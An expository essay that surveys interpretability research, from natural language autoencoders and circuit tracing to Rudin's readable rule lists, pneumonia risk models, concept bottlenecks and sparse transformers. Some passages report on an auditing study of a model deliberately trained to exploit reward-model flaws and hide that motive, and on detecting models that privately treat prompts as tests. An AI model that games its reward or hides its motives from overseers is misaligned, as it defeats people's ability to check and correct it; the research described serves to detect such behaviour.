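An agency that asked its network for reasons could get the same sort of reply. Circuit tracing does better on this sum, but it often fails to produce a usable explanation. Knowledge Atlas' *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a page of reading notes on the paper, reports that the researchers got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic itself claimed to have clarified only part of what happens inside the model. Neuronpedia, a site that hosts interpretability tools, records that researchers at several laboratories have since replicated and extended the work.

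### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026 Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which describes a method that needs neither labels nor graphs. The method uses two copies of the model to be explained, called the verbalizer and the reconstructor. The verbalizer receives a single activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. The closer the reproduction is to the original activation, the higher the verbalizer's reward.

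Untrained copies write nonsense, so the researchers first gave them practice on summaries that another Claude model had written. They measure progress by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and a score of 1 is perfect. Training first on the summaries brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and training on the reward then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The reward does not measure whether the text is true, or even whether it is readable English. In some early runs that skipped the training on summaries, the score rose while the text became garbled.

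With the practice stage, the text is readable and sometimes useful. The team gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, the text for the line break mentioned "rabbit". To test whether this affected the second line, the researchers edited the text to describe a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the edit worked only about half the time.

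In another case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations kept mentioning a Russian-speaking user well before the model switched languages, which led the team to suspect faulty training data. They found training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

The most direct test of usefulness was an audit game, in which an AI auditor had to discover the motive behind a model's odd behaviour. Anthropic had trained the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit 47 supposed flaws in the software that scores models during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Its odd behaviour included adding chocolate to recipes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with the new tool succeeded between 12 and 15 per cent of the time without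 seeing the training data. Auditors with other tools, including sparse autoencoders, succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time.

That is a real improvement on a hard task, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of runs. Anthropic tested its own model with its own method and used a Claude model as the judge, after widening the judge's rules to credit evidence from inside the network. When auditors could search the documents that had planted the motive, search alone did well, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found no benefit from the explanations.

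Anthropic has also used the tool in safety tests to look for signs that a model is treating a prompt as a test without mentioning this in its output. In a test of destructive coding, the explanations contained such signs 16 per cent of the time, although the model's written output never mentioned the possibility. In real conversations with users, they appeared less than 1 per cent of the time. The researchers could not check directly whether the model was treating a prompt as a test, so they rewrote test prompts to look more like ordinary use. The signs tended to become less frequent, as would be expected if the explanations reflected something real.

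### How much of the text is true

Rebuilding an activation from a text tests whether the text contains enough information, but as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, it doesn't test whether the text describes the activation correctly. A wrong description can still pass if the system that rebuilds the activation has learned which texts are produced for which activations.

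*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured how much a false claim in an explanation affects the reconstruction of the activation it describes. The researchers changed one claim in each explanation to something false, then asked a stand-in for the reconstructor to pick the matching activation out of 40. It succeeded 95.0 per cent of the time with the original explanations and 94.9 per cent with the falsified ones. On average, a false claim moved the reconstruction about 0.06 degrees further from its target, while swapping in the explanation of another activation moved it by almost 24 degrees. Training that rewards reconstruction therefore barely penalises any single false claim.

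In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check the claims in explanations from the four public versions of Anthropic's explanation tool. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims had no support in the source text or contradicted it. For example, one source sentence said that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly identified that the passage was about somebody's real name, but gave several wrong names, including Kristopher Ellis.

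That percentage measures support from the source text, which Lek and colleagues explicitly distinguish from accuracy about the network. Textual support is a poor standard for a tool whose best use is to reveal things the text leaves out. One explanation produced during a safety test included the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario", which would fail that standard. But the invented names are wrong, and if a tool makes this many errors in details people can check, they have little reason to trust its other details.

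The general theme of an explanation is more reliable than its details. Another language model, given only the explanations from the public versions, could pick the true continuation of a passage out of ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) flipped specific claims in one of those versions' explanations, one at a time, and detected an effect on the reconstruction for only about 2 per cent of them. He calls this a lower bound because his test misses some real effects, but the reconstruction evidently depended on the gist. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to read for themes, trust claims that recur across neighbouring words, and confirm anything important by other means.

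It is less clear whether more training reduces false claims. In Anthropic's runs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. When Lek and colleagues repeated the procedure on three open models, the rate rose. Dingeto found that pairs of modules trained on small artificial data sets developed private codes, in which false wording carried real information between them. Anthropic looked for such codes in its large models and found little sign of them, since paraphrasing the text or translating it into French barely worsened the reconstruction.

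### Predicting what the model will do

An explanation should help someone predict what would happen if the input were different. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?* on behaviour that nobody had deliberately planted. In one case, the open model Gemma misstated the range of a function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 attempts. When the parameters were renamed "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

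The researchers collected many such experiments. They gave an AI predictor the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also consult sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or activation oracles (models that answer questions about an activation). Predictors with these tools did no better than those that only read the conversation. The result held for predictors from three different companies, and for a setup in which another model searched overnight for better ways to use the tools. Three of the four authors had worked on Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, so they had no obvious motive to find them unhelpful.

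The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature in the prompt and the behaviour, but it included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour. Similarly, *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that a better reconstruction of the activation did not necessarily give a better reconstruction of what the model went on to do.

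This test was harder in one respect than the audit game, where someone had planted a single strong motive for the tools to find. The predictor was also not allowed to intervene on the model, whereas anyone with ordinary access can make the edit and run the model again, as the benefits office could with its altered applications. Running the experiment is the better way to answer a question that specific. Explanations from inside the network are more useful for suggesting which experiment to run.

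### Words a model is ready to say

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic took a narrower approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). They asked which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. For each layer, they measured how a tiny change in the activation would alter the model's final layer, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts. This gave them a fixed table of numbers that converts any activation at that layer into a ranked list of words. They call it the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a table. The lens doesn't use a second language model, which could make things up.

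When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" ranked high on the list just before the model gave that answer. When they swapped the component for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model answered "Rugby". In another trial, they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The list showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven", though neither word appeared in the copied sentence.

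Only a small part of the network's activity takes this form. Gurnee and colleagues split the internal representation of a concept into the part the lens could express and the remainder. The expressible part typically accounted for 6 or 7 per cent of the variance. Yet swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainder. Anthropic says that when the expressible part was blocked throughout the network, Claude still conversed normally but lost its higher-order functions.

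The lens handles only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its lists are mostly unreadable in the first third of the network. It would also reveal little about the processes behind grammar or simple recall, which continue without the expressible part. An inspector looking for a hidden plan might accept that last limitation, but an applicant who wants to know whether a quirk of her scanned form affected the verdict might be asking about processes the lens can't show.

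### The case for explaining afterwards, and how far it reaches

These methods all leave the model unchanged, so a company can use the strongest system it can make or buy, and others can study it later with tools that didn't exist when it was trained. They can also look for things no designer thought to record, such as the faulty Russian training data. Rudin objects that a high-stakes decision should not depend on an explanation that may be wrong about the model. Her objection is strongest when nobody can check the explanation. A laboratory can treat a doubtful explanation as a lead and run more experiments, but the housing applicant would receive it in a letter as the reason for her refusal.

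The computation required limits how much of a model's activity anyone can examine. A natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for each activation it explains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that explaining every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens, so they explain only a sample. They also had to train two full copies of the model. For Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, the main stage of training took a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors.

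Nobody appears to have measured what share of a large model's computation these methods account for, and the published figures measure other things. The 0.6 to 0.8 for natural language autoencoders describes how well a text recovers activations at one layer, and a text full of false details can score well. For circuit tracing, the reading notes in Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing* report that the largest replacement model chose the same most likely next token as the original on 50 per cent of prompts, which measures agreement in output. The words picked out by the Jacobian lens account for at most a tenth of the variance in activations at any layer. That figure can't be converted into a share of the computation either, because in the swapping experiments a small part of the variance affected the answer far more than all the rest combined.

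## Predictive models simple enough to read

The methods in the previous section all start with an existing model that nobody can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) advises against building such a model for decisions about bail, loans or medical treatment. The data for these decisions usually come as a table, with a row for each person and a column for each fact. Her argument rests on two claims, one about explanations and one about how many good models a dataset allows.

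### Why an imitation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a readable model that imitates an opaque one. If the imitation agreed with the opaque model in every case, the owner could use it instead of the original. An explanation that people need alongside an opaque model must therefore disagree with it in some cases. If the two agree 90 per cent of the time, the explanation is wrong about one decision in ten, and the reader can't tell which.

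A model that imitates another can also match its predictions for different reasons. In the criminal records Rudin has studied, age and past offences correlate with race. An imitation could use race to match most of the original's predictions. An explanation based on it would then attribute a defendant's predicted arrest to his being black, even if the original had no information about race. Rudin thinks ProPublica, a news organisation, made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. Its reporters fitted a simple model that included race to the COMPAS scores, then accused COMPAS itself of depending on race.

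This argument works against explanations that imitate a model, including the local imitations that LIME produces, but not against all explanations. Rudin describes a lending model with hundreds of grounds for refusal. The one ground that applied to an applicant explains her refusal exactly, as her path through a large decision tree would, but the lender still needs the full model for everyone else. The argument also doesn't cover experiments inside a network, such as the one that changed "rabbit" to "mouse", because they don't produce a copy that could replace the network.

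### Many good models, and perhaps a readable one

Rudin also argues that if many varied models have accuracy within a small margin of the best, at least one of them is probably simple enough to read. She calls all the models within that margin the Rashomon set. Very different methods often score about the same on the same table of data, which suggests that the set is often large.

The argument supports only "probably" because it doesn't guarantee a readable member. We have good reason to expect one when the outcome is hard to predict. Nobody can say with much confidence who will be arrested in the next two years, so even the best model makes many mistakes, and a short one may make only a few more. That reason doesn't apply when the input almost determines the answer, as a clear photograph of a dog does.

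A readable model may also be very hard to find, even when one exists. Rudin mentions a collaborator who spent months trying to build a medical scoring sheet by hand, adding and removing items and rounding the points.

### A rule list for predicting arrest

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the user reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. Rudin gives this one for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

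1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These rules are the whole model. It predicts arrest for a 23-year-old with two prior offences and no arrest for a 24-year-old with the same record. A defence lawyer could object to the age cut-off, or to the use of sex in the first rule. A judge could also see that the rules don't include the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS doesn't include it either, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

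The list looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS derived it from data. CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses mathematical results to discard large groups of lists at once. It found the best list for records from Broward County, Florida, in under a minute.

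On those records, the list and COMPAS were similarly accurate, although COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information. A long form also gives staff more chances to make mistakes. If staff mistype 1 per cent of the answers, about 73 per cent of 130-item forms will contain at least one error.

However, comparing readable models with COMPAS is a poor test of whether they can match opaque ones. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says it would probably be readable if its owner published it. Her better evidence comes from two earlier studies, which found that readable models predicted reoffending about as well as standard machine-learning methods.

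### One curve for each feature

Rules divide people into groups with sharp edges. A generalized additive model, or GAM, can represent gradual change:

g(E[y]) = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + …

Each x is a feature, such as age or temperature, and each f is a curve that converts the feature's value into points. The model adds the points to a baseline, b. E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability p of a yes. The function g converts that probability to a scale on which the points add up, usually the log odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)).

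Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted such a model to the risk of dying from pneumonia. About one patient in ten died, which gives a baseline log-odds of about −2.2. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If nothing else contributes, the total for a patient with both is at least about −0.85, which corresponds to a 30 per cent risk of death. A doctor can see from the age curve alone that risk is flat up to 50 and climbs steeply from the late sixties.

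A plain GAM can't represent a feature whose effect depends on another feature. Caruana and colleagues therefore used an extended version, GA2M, which adds terms for selected pairs of features and displays each pair as a heat map. Their pneumonia model had 46 features and used ten of the 1,035 possible pairs.

### The asthma rule

The pneumonia data came from a project in the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. Another method learned readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

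Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. If a hospital had used this pattern to decide whom to send home, it would have denied asthma patients the care that reduced their risk of dying.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern about asthma. They knew several ways to correct for it, but had no way to know what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received more intensive treatment, and the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The team chose logistic regression, a simpler model that gives each feature a single weight. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

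Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets, which covered 14,199 patients, to test whether doctors still had to give up accuracy to get a readable model. They also worked on a newer problem, predicting which patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. They measured accuracy by AUC, which for pneumonia is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

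| Model | Readable? | Pneumonia deaths (AUC) | 30-day readmission (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The GA2M beat both opaque models on pneumonia and practically tied with the better one on readmission. The comparison leaves out the original neural networks, which, according to Caruana and colleagues, had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this data set. They therefore probably matched the GA2M or did very slightly better.

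The asthma effect was clearly visible in the new model, and an expert could delete or redraw its curve. The model also predicted lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The 1990s team hadn't noticed these patterns, which may have the same cause. The data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had entered every normal rate as zero, and this made the heart rate curve look strange.

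The models became harder to read as they grew. The readmission model had more than 4,000 terms and, as with XCON, nobody could hold the whole model in mind, so Caruana and colleagues presented only the terms that contributed most to a given patient's risk. For one patient with a 93 per cent predicted chance of readmission, these included 19 hospital stays in the past year. The curves also show how the model uses a feature, which may differ from the feature's actual effect on patients. If a feature is removed and the model retrained, the other curves can change to compensate.

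### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

In 2018 FICO, the American credit-scoring company, ran a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan default and then explain it. Rudin's team built a readable additive model instead and won the FICO Recognition Prize. She reports that readable and opaque models performed equally well on the data. This is her own account, as a member of the team, and it covers only one data set. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, Rudin and Carlson (2019) make the much broader claim that an accurate and readable model can "pretty much always" be found.

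Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *TabArena*. They examined 1,053 data sets from earlier research, kept 51 that represented realistic prediction problems, and ran 16 kinds of model on them. They rank the models by Elo, the rating system used in chess, with a standard random forest fixed at 1,000. A model rated 400 points above another is expected to win ten times for every loss. One readable model in the test was the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a widely used version of GA2M. The last column below converts ratings from one of the TabArena leaderboards into expected results against the EBM.

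| Model | Elo | Expected share of data sets on which it beats EBM |
|---|---|---|
| Best neural network | 1,569 | 83% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,532 | 80% |
| EBM | 1,292 | – |
| Random forest, default settings | 1,000 | 16% |
| Linear model | 919 | 10% |

EBM clearly beats the older readable models and an untuned random forest, which is opaque, but it usually loses to the best opaque models. Elo ratings count wins but ignore their size, so a model that loses narrowly on every data set gets a very poor rating. That may be why *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes EBM as competitive with XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, on several standard data sets. That comparison relies on benchmarks from the documentation of EBM's own software package, so it deserves less weight than TabArena.

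Tabular foundation models, a newer kind of network, have since raised the standard. Developers train a model such as TabPFN on a huge number of tables, most of them artificial. The user then gives it a new table with known outcomes, and it predicts the missing ones without further training. *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical advantage over boosted trees at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average score of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost across 49 data sets. In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) list 99 entries on the TabArena leaderboard, with the leading network at 1,957 and linear models far below. Their own network ranked only eleventh, so they had little reason to overstate the leaders' results.

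These networks are opaque. According to *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), most work on explaining tabular models scores the importance of each input after the fact, although the study found some interpretable structure inside TabPFN. *TabTune* and *A Mechanistic Study* compare one opaque model with another, so they don't measure the performance gap between the newest networks and the best readable model. But boosted trees usually beat EBM, and the new networks usually beat boosted trees, so Rudin's claim that the gap is often insignificant is harder to defend now than it was in 2018. Readable models are improving too. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a network designed to be readable that matched XGBoost on two data sets and fell slightly short on three.

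An advantage of 2 to 4 points means 200 to 400 more correct decisions in every 10,000, which many organisations would be reluctant to give up. However, benchmark scores can overstate the benefit. TabArena uses only problems suited to a random split into training and test data. If the pneumonia records were split this way, the asthma patients in the test set would also have received intensive care, so a model that had learned the dangerous rule would score higher.

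Benchmarks also fix the data in advance, so they don't measure one of the main advantages of a readable model, which is that it helps people find errors in the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on any fixed version of the data. She says her team made much larger gains by reading the models and correcting the data errors this revealed.

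### Images and language

Rudin accepts that deep networks far outperform other methods on images, and that a short list of pixels would explain nothing. She proposes a different standard of readability for images, based on how experts explain what they see. In her example, a network compares parts of a bird photograph with parts of its training photographs. It adds up the similarities, so a bird whose throat and feathers resemble those of a clay-colored sparrow is classified as one. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were adapted from.

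This is a much weaker kind of readability than the rule list offers. The reader can see which parts of the photographs matched and how much each match counted, but a deep network still calculates the similarity, and nobody can follow that calculation. A sparrow's throat might match because of its colour, its texture or the lighting, and the reader can't tell which. The claim that a readable model exists therefore holds for images only in this weaker sense of "readable".

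The claim that an accurate model can also be simple enough to read probably fails for models that write text. Rudin's worked examples cover rules, scoring sheets and images. To complete the sentence "The capital of Burkina Faso is", a model has to store the answer somewhere, and a general-purpose language model needs an enormous number of such facts as well as the grammar to express them. Even if countless language models are equally good, they may all be far too long to read. A narrow task, such as sending complaints to the right department, is more promising because a short list of keywords might be enough.

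### Whether readers catch the mistakes

The doctors in the pneumonia project read a model before anyone used it on patients. Many readable models are instead meant for people who see a prediction alongside the model's workings and must decide whether to accept it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) studied this situation in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using four experiments with 3,800 people in total, recruited online.

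Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a simple linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and some participants could see its weights while others saw only its prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the predictions were identical for those used in the main comparisons, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

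In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature model with its weights were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without weights. The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with prices closer to the national average, gave the same result.

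In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that seeing the weights had distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that the apartment was unusual. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the error when there was no warning, but made no significant difference when there was one. Information overload is a plausible explanation, though the experiments didn't measure attention directly.

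The participants were members of the public judging one type of model on one task, and the researchers say that doctors or data scientists might behave differently. The study is still strong evidence against assuming that a visible model will help its users notice errors. But reading a model can reveal faults. The researchers designed the misleading apartment after seeing from the weights that the model overvalued bathrooms. Like the pneumonia team, they were looking for faults, whereas the participants were trying to price an apartment.

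### Testing instead of reading

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that in medicine, whether an AI system works matters more than whether anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before they knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully understand how lithium stabilises mood. They rely on these drugs because trials have shown their effects, whereas convincing medical theories have often turned out to be wrong. London would hold AI systems to a similar standard and limit each one to the tasks for which researchers have tested its accuracy and reliability.

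Caruana (2017) took the opposite position in a talk on healthcare. He argued that a model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95 on test data, would still not be safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

The asthma rule shows why a good score on old records isn't enough. London's standard could instead require a trial like those for drugs, which measure what happens when doctors actually use the drug. A trial in which the model decided who went home could have revealed the danger to asthma patients, but only after some of them had died. Reading the rule revealed it before any patient was at risk.

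Doctors can still miss problems when they read a model. They noticed the asthma rule because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They would miss a harmful pattern that sounded medically reasonable, though a trial might reveal it. Caruana and colleagues also could not tell from the curves alone whether chronic lung disease and chest pain were further cases of the same problem, so they recommended investigating before anyone changed the model.

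## Neural networks built with human-readable inner parts

Rudin's bird network shows which photographs match but not why. A concept bottleneck model uses named features. One part of the network turns the input into scores for concepts that people chose in advance, such as "black wing", and a second part makes the prediction from those scores alone. The design resembles the benefits office's table and Rule 14, except that developers train both parts from examples.

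### Grading knees and identifying birds

Early versions of this design were less accurate than end-to-end networks, which gave the impression that using readable concepts always reduced accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) challenged that view on two tasks. The first was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays using ten signs that radiologists already record, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second was to identify 200 species of bird from photographs using 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape.

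Each training example needs a correct answer, y, and correct values for the concepts, c. If g is the part that predicts the concepts and f is the part that predicts the answer, joint training minimises

(error of f(g(x)) against y) + λ × (error of g(x) against c)

The setting λ determines how much weight training gives the concepts relative to the answer. When λ is zero, training does not push the middle layer to match its labels. Koh and colleagues also tried training g first and then f on g's output ("sequential"), and training f on the true concept values, separately from g ("independent").

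| Model | Knees: typical error in grade (scale of 0 to 3) | Birds: share misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck did not make the model less accurate on knees, and it lowered accuracy on birds by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points, but it lets a person correct the model. If the model predicts a bone spur and the radiologist sees only a smudge, she can change that score and f will recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. However, no radiologist used the system, and the simulation treated every correction as right.

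The study also compared building concepts into a network with looking for them afterwards. Simple classifiers trained to predict the bird attributes from the standard network's activations were wrong about 9 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for the bottleneck models.

Using concepts also reduced errors when the backgrounds changed. The researchers pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misidentified 63 per cent of the birds, compared with 48 per cent for the joint bottleneck.

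Someone has to label all those concepts before training starts. On the knee X-rays, this extra work was partly offset because a sequential bottleneck needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard network.

### Scores that carry more than their names

A concept score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a benefits model has a concept called "lives with a partner", and it gives couples in one postcode a score of 0.81 and couples in another 0.84. A clerk would read both as "yes", but the second part of the model could learn to use the difference to refuse couples in the second postcode. Joint training encourages leakage because any extra information that improves the final answer lowers the total error.

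Koh and colleagues found an early sign of leakage on the knee task. When they set λ very low, replacing the model's concept scores with the true values made its grades slightly worse. The second part had evidently learned to use scores that no longer measured the concepts they were labeled with. Joint training also lets a model adjust its concepts to improve its answers, so some of the joint bird model's advantage over the other two bottlenecks may come from leakage.

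In 2021 Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated the problem more directly. They trained a network on two concepts, whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, and then used only the scores for those concepts to classify the other digits as odd or even. The scores predicted this better than chance, even though neither concept has any bearing on whether a 7 is odd, and the obvious remedies did not fully fix the problem.

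*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used after-the-fact methods to find which pixels influenced each concept score, and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. Adebayo's randomisation test showed that such methods are doubtful evidence on their own, but there is a good reason to expect this result for birds. The training labels were assigned by species, so a crow was labelled black-winged even in a photograph that hid its wings. A network could therefore get "black wing" right by recognising a crow, even though it is meant to infer the species from concepts such as wing colour.

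Several remedies limit what a score can carry, usually at some cost:

- Training the two parts independently removes the incentive to smuggle information through. This gave the best results after corrections, but on birds it was much less accurate than joint training without them.
- Koh and colleagues fed the second part of the bird model probabilities between 0 and 1 instead of unrestricted scores. Corrections then worked better, but the share of misidentified birds rose from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent.
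- Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a training penalty for any information in a score beyond what its concept requires. They argue that ordinary training only ensures that a score predicts its concept, and does nothing to keep other information out.
- *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the scores with a plain-language caption and trains a separate text classifier on the captions. Training never rewards the captioner for helping the classifier. A caption that mentions a coffee shop might still mislead the classifier, but a reader could see it.

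### Concepts in language models

No short list of concepts covers everything a language model might write about, though ten signs may be enough to grade a knee. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a bottleneck may discard information that its concepts don't cover. One solution is to add a second, unlabelled channel beside the concepts and train the model to keep information about the concepts out of it. Without that training, the channel could duplicate a concept, and a person who corrected the concept would change only one of the two copies.

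*From Found to Designed* (2026), which argues that developers should treat concepts as a basic design choice, cites 2025 work by Chung-En Sun and colleagues as a recent example. Sun's team added concept layers to existing language models and reported accuracy competitive with ordinary models at sorting texts into categories. To generate text, they adapted a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly weights) and used an unlabelled channel of the kind the survey describes. Because they started from a finished model, we can learn little from their results about the cost of training a large one this way from the beginning.

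### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the connections between neurons but not the concepts the network could learn. A transformer is the type of network behind nearly all language models, and normally almost all of its weights are nonzero. After each training step, the OpenAI team set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which made it harder for the network to spread one concept across many neurons.

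The researchers trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could do it with everything else frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well overall. Removing only a task's circuit badly damaged performance on that task.

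The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and a second responds positively to double marks and negatively to single ones. A later part of the network uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The researchers worked out the roles of these neurons, which had not been named in advance, by reading the connections and testing them.

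In another task, the model had to close a list with either one bracket or two. Gao and colleagues saw from the circuit that the model measured how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The tools in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments did not improve predictions of this kind.

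Gao and colleagues analysed only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The brackets circuit was already much less tidy than the one for quotation marks. Its six main channels had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the team doubted that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. Some neurons still served more than one purpose.

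OpenAI released the models, so other researchers can check them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined individual weights in one of OpenAI's models and in a separate pair of sparse and ordinary models trained on simple stories. It reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

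OpenAI estimates that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips are fastest when they multiply large, solid blocks of numbers, and scattered weights don't form such blocks. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Gao and colleagues expect some improvement from better software and training methods, but say that sparse models of this kind can never match the hardware efficiency of ordinary ones.

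### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, an American company, has taken concept bottlenecks furthest in language models. In its February launch announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company described its model as the first that can trace any token it generates to its input, to concepts people understand and to its training data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues published a full technical account, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), in August. The team includes Julius Adebayo, who ran the randomisation test on saliency maps. All the performance figures below come from the company.

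The model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in hidden words and can generate several tokens at once. Guide Labs built an automatic system that extracted tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts and labelled the passages in the training text. People could not have labelled that much text by hand, so the concept names depend on another opaque model.

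Just before the model chooses a token, a concept module splits its internal state into three parts:

state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The final step is linear, so the score for each possible next token is exactly the sum of what the three parts contribute. If the concept "football" contributes 4 of the 9 points in the score for the word "goal", removing that contribution leaves exactly 5. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts can contribute to each score.

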